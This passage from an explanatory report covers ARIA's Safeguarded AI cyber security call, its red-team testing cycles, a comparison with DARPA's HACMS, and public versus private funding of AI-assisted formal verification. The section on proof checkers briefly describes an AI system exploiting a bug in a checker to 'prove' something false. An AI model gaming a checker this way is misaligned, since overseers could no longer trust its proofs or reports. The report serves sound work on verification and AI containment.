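The software has to keep this true when somebody adds a device, changes its keys or withdraws its access. If an employee's laptop is off when a colleague loses access, the laptop cannot receive the new list and may still accept the colleague's device when it is switched back on. A proof about the central software would miss this problem unless the specification also covered old lists on other devices. The proposed proof also assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that somebody has correctly identified each user.

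Another suggestion is a verified server for SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. The call also covers projects to protect the computers that run AI models, to stop customers from reading each other's data and thieves from copying the weights. Proof checkers are included too. An AI system that keeps searching for a proof the checker will accept might find a bug in the checker and "prove" something false, so bugs that mathematicians rarely encountered could become a practical danger.

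In each cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one week, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose the next target. The red team can watch throughout the building phase, and no organisation may serve on both sides. ARIA will judge the blue teams on their specifications, their prospects for adoption and how well their software resists attack.

The red team will have only one week and will be testing several systems at once. By the formula used earlier for HACMS, attackers who need 12 weeks on average to find a usable flaw have a 92 per cent chance of finding none in one week, compared with 61 per cent in six. The red team may do better than this, because it can prepare during the six weeks of building and use AI to search. But a system that survives a single cycle will have passed a weaker test than the HACMS quadcopter. Repeated attacks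 on the same software would provide better evidence, and the call allows teams to extend earlier work.

The call estimates that a robust defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020 and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of attacks to weaknesses in code, which gives £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion. That is the cost of all such weaknesses, so it is almost no guide to what a few verified components would save. The better argument for the call is that it tests, at modest cost, whether small teams can now do what took the seL4 researchers years.

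ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work on 1 September. By early October it had not named them, and according to the funding page of Ammann's programme, an announcement would come "in the coming months". Applications for further blue teams remained open. The first week of attacks was not due until mid-October, even on the original timetable.

### Safeguarded AI and HACMS compared

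| | HACMS | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Probably well over $60 million | £59 million |
| Length | 2012 to 2017 | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 |
| Object verified | Software on drones, a helicopter and army vehicles | At first, AI systems' actions in particular fields; now mainly security software |
| Test | Red team, six weeks in each of the first two phases | Red team, one week in every eight |
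| Intended user | US armed services and their suppliers | Infrastructure operators, software developers and AI companies |
| Licence | seL4 open source from 2014; access to Little Bird restricted | Tools open by default; proofs and specifications published; products may be proprietary |
| Plan for upkeep | Transition to the services; seL4 got its own foundation only in 2020 | Still an open question in May 2026 |

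The HACMS teams kept the same main vehicles for years, so they could compare each rebuilt vehicle with the original. Safeguarded AI can change its targets every eight weeks. This suits a field where the tools improve within months, but it will make progress harder to measure.

DARPA also had Boeing under contract from the start, whereas ARIA is asking small teams to find a route to users. ARIA will introduce them to infrastructure operators and may pay extra when a product is ready for wider use. It rejects projects with no plausible way into service, which is sensible given how slowly the HACMS results spread. The teams must still find customers for formal proof, and earlier sellers found few.

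Upkeep is the weakest part of the plan. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open tools as unsettled questions. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher says that every programme is temporary and that the question is "who comes onto the field next?" Fisher now asks each director for a plan to get results into use. When CSIRO left seL4, the researchers began to look for new sponsors only after the decision had been made. Safeguarded AI has more than a year to avoid the same problem.

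### Other governments

Few public programmes combine AI and formal verification as directly as Safeguarded AI. DARPA came closest to its original aim with Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017 and studied vehicles whose controllers learn from data. Its researchers combined proofs made during design with monitors that watched the vehicle in operation. PROVERS, which helps pay for seL4's newer proofs, is about ordinary software. Fisher also led DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Such repairs can make software much safer, but they don't prove that no other flaws remain.

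Britain also pays for proof through the NCSC, which supported seL4's security proofs for 64-bit Arm. Those proofs are complete, and Proofcraft (2026) has started on the proof about how a system is set up. The NCSC bought a particular proof about a kernel it already uses, while ARIA is paying for methods and components that may or may not find users. Germany's Cyberagentur falls between the two, since its contracts fund new research but include extensions to seL4.

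These kernel projects could help to contain AI agents (see the previous section), but nobody is funding them mainly for that purpose. Estimates of public funding for "AI assurance" therefore depend on whether they include verified software that an AI system might one day run on.

### What private money buys

ARIA's decision in November 2025 raises a question about the rest of the programme. If companies will produce proof-writing models without public help, they might also produce the tools and the verified software.

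Private companies have already paid for much of the first. Ammann's reading list includes a Google DeepMind system that proves competition mathematics problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek released its model, while Google DeepMind published its method without the model. Harmonic, an American start-up whose system writes proofs in Lean, raised $100 million in July 2025, somewhat more than the cost of ARIA's whole programme. Investors evidently see a business in AI that can check its own reasoning, but most of these systems began with mathematics, where other people had already stated the problems precisely.

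Software companies do share some of what they build. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Cedar, Amazon's open-source and partly verified language for access rules, as a way to limit what AI agents may do. It also lists tools from Capital One and Microsoft that look for flaws or automate attacks. These tools help defenders, but they cannot show that no flaws remain.

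Privately funded work has produced both open and proprietary results, and a company's business usually explains which. Amazon makes money by renting out computing, so it can give Cedar away. A start-up that sells access to a proof-writing model has less reason to publish the model, though it can publish individual proofs as advertisements. Neither company has much reason to pay for a specification that mainly benefits its competitors.

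The xv6 proof complicates ARIA's case for a new database and mathematical language, because two researchers completed it with a commercial AI agent and an existing proof assistant. A public funder could reasonably conclude that it should pay people like them to verify more software instead of funding new tools. However, the proof ran to more than a million lines, and proofs about larger systems may well need better ways to be stored and reused, as Ammann argues.

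Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies were "eager for new, challenging tasks" on which to train their models, and that verified firewalls and encryption software could supply them. If the companies want such tasks badly enough, they might pay for them without public money. But each company would then have a reason to keep its tasks from competitors, whereas anyone can use ARIA's. Other researchers could also check whether ARIA's tasks reward proofs of anything worth knowing.

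ARIA therefore has a stronger case for funding specifications, published proofs and independent attack tests than for funding a general ability to write proofs. Its cyber security call partly reflects this by requiring teams to publish every specification and proof, though they keep ownership of their software. If they have taken no steps to sell or deploy the software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence.

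A team that wants to keep its code secret will find these terms hard to reconcile. To recheck a proof like seL4's, an outsider needs the code in a form that the proof assistant can read, so publishing the proof may reveal most of the program. Ammann's plan mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, but says that adapting them needs more research. Until that research is done, ARIA may have to choose between requiring proofs that anyone can check and including companies that prefer to protect their code.

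How much Britain benefits from ARIA's spending is also disputed. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, criticise ARIA for giving British public money to American companies, some of which already had billionaire investors. They were writing about the agency as a whole, not about Safeguarded AI. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams in Britain and that its contracts with foreign organisations bring benefits back to the country. For the cyber security call, it normally requires more than half of the spending and working time to be in the UK. That keeps jobs and skills in the country while the funding lasts, but people anywhere will be able to use the published proofs, just as they can use the seL4 proofs that Australian taxpayers paid for.
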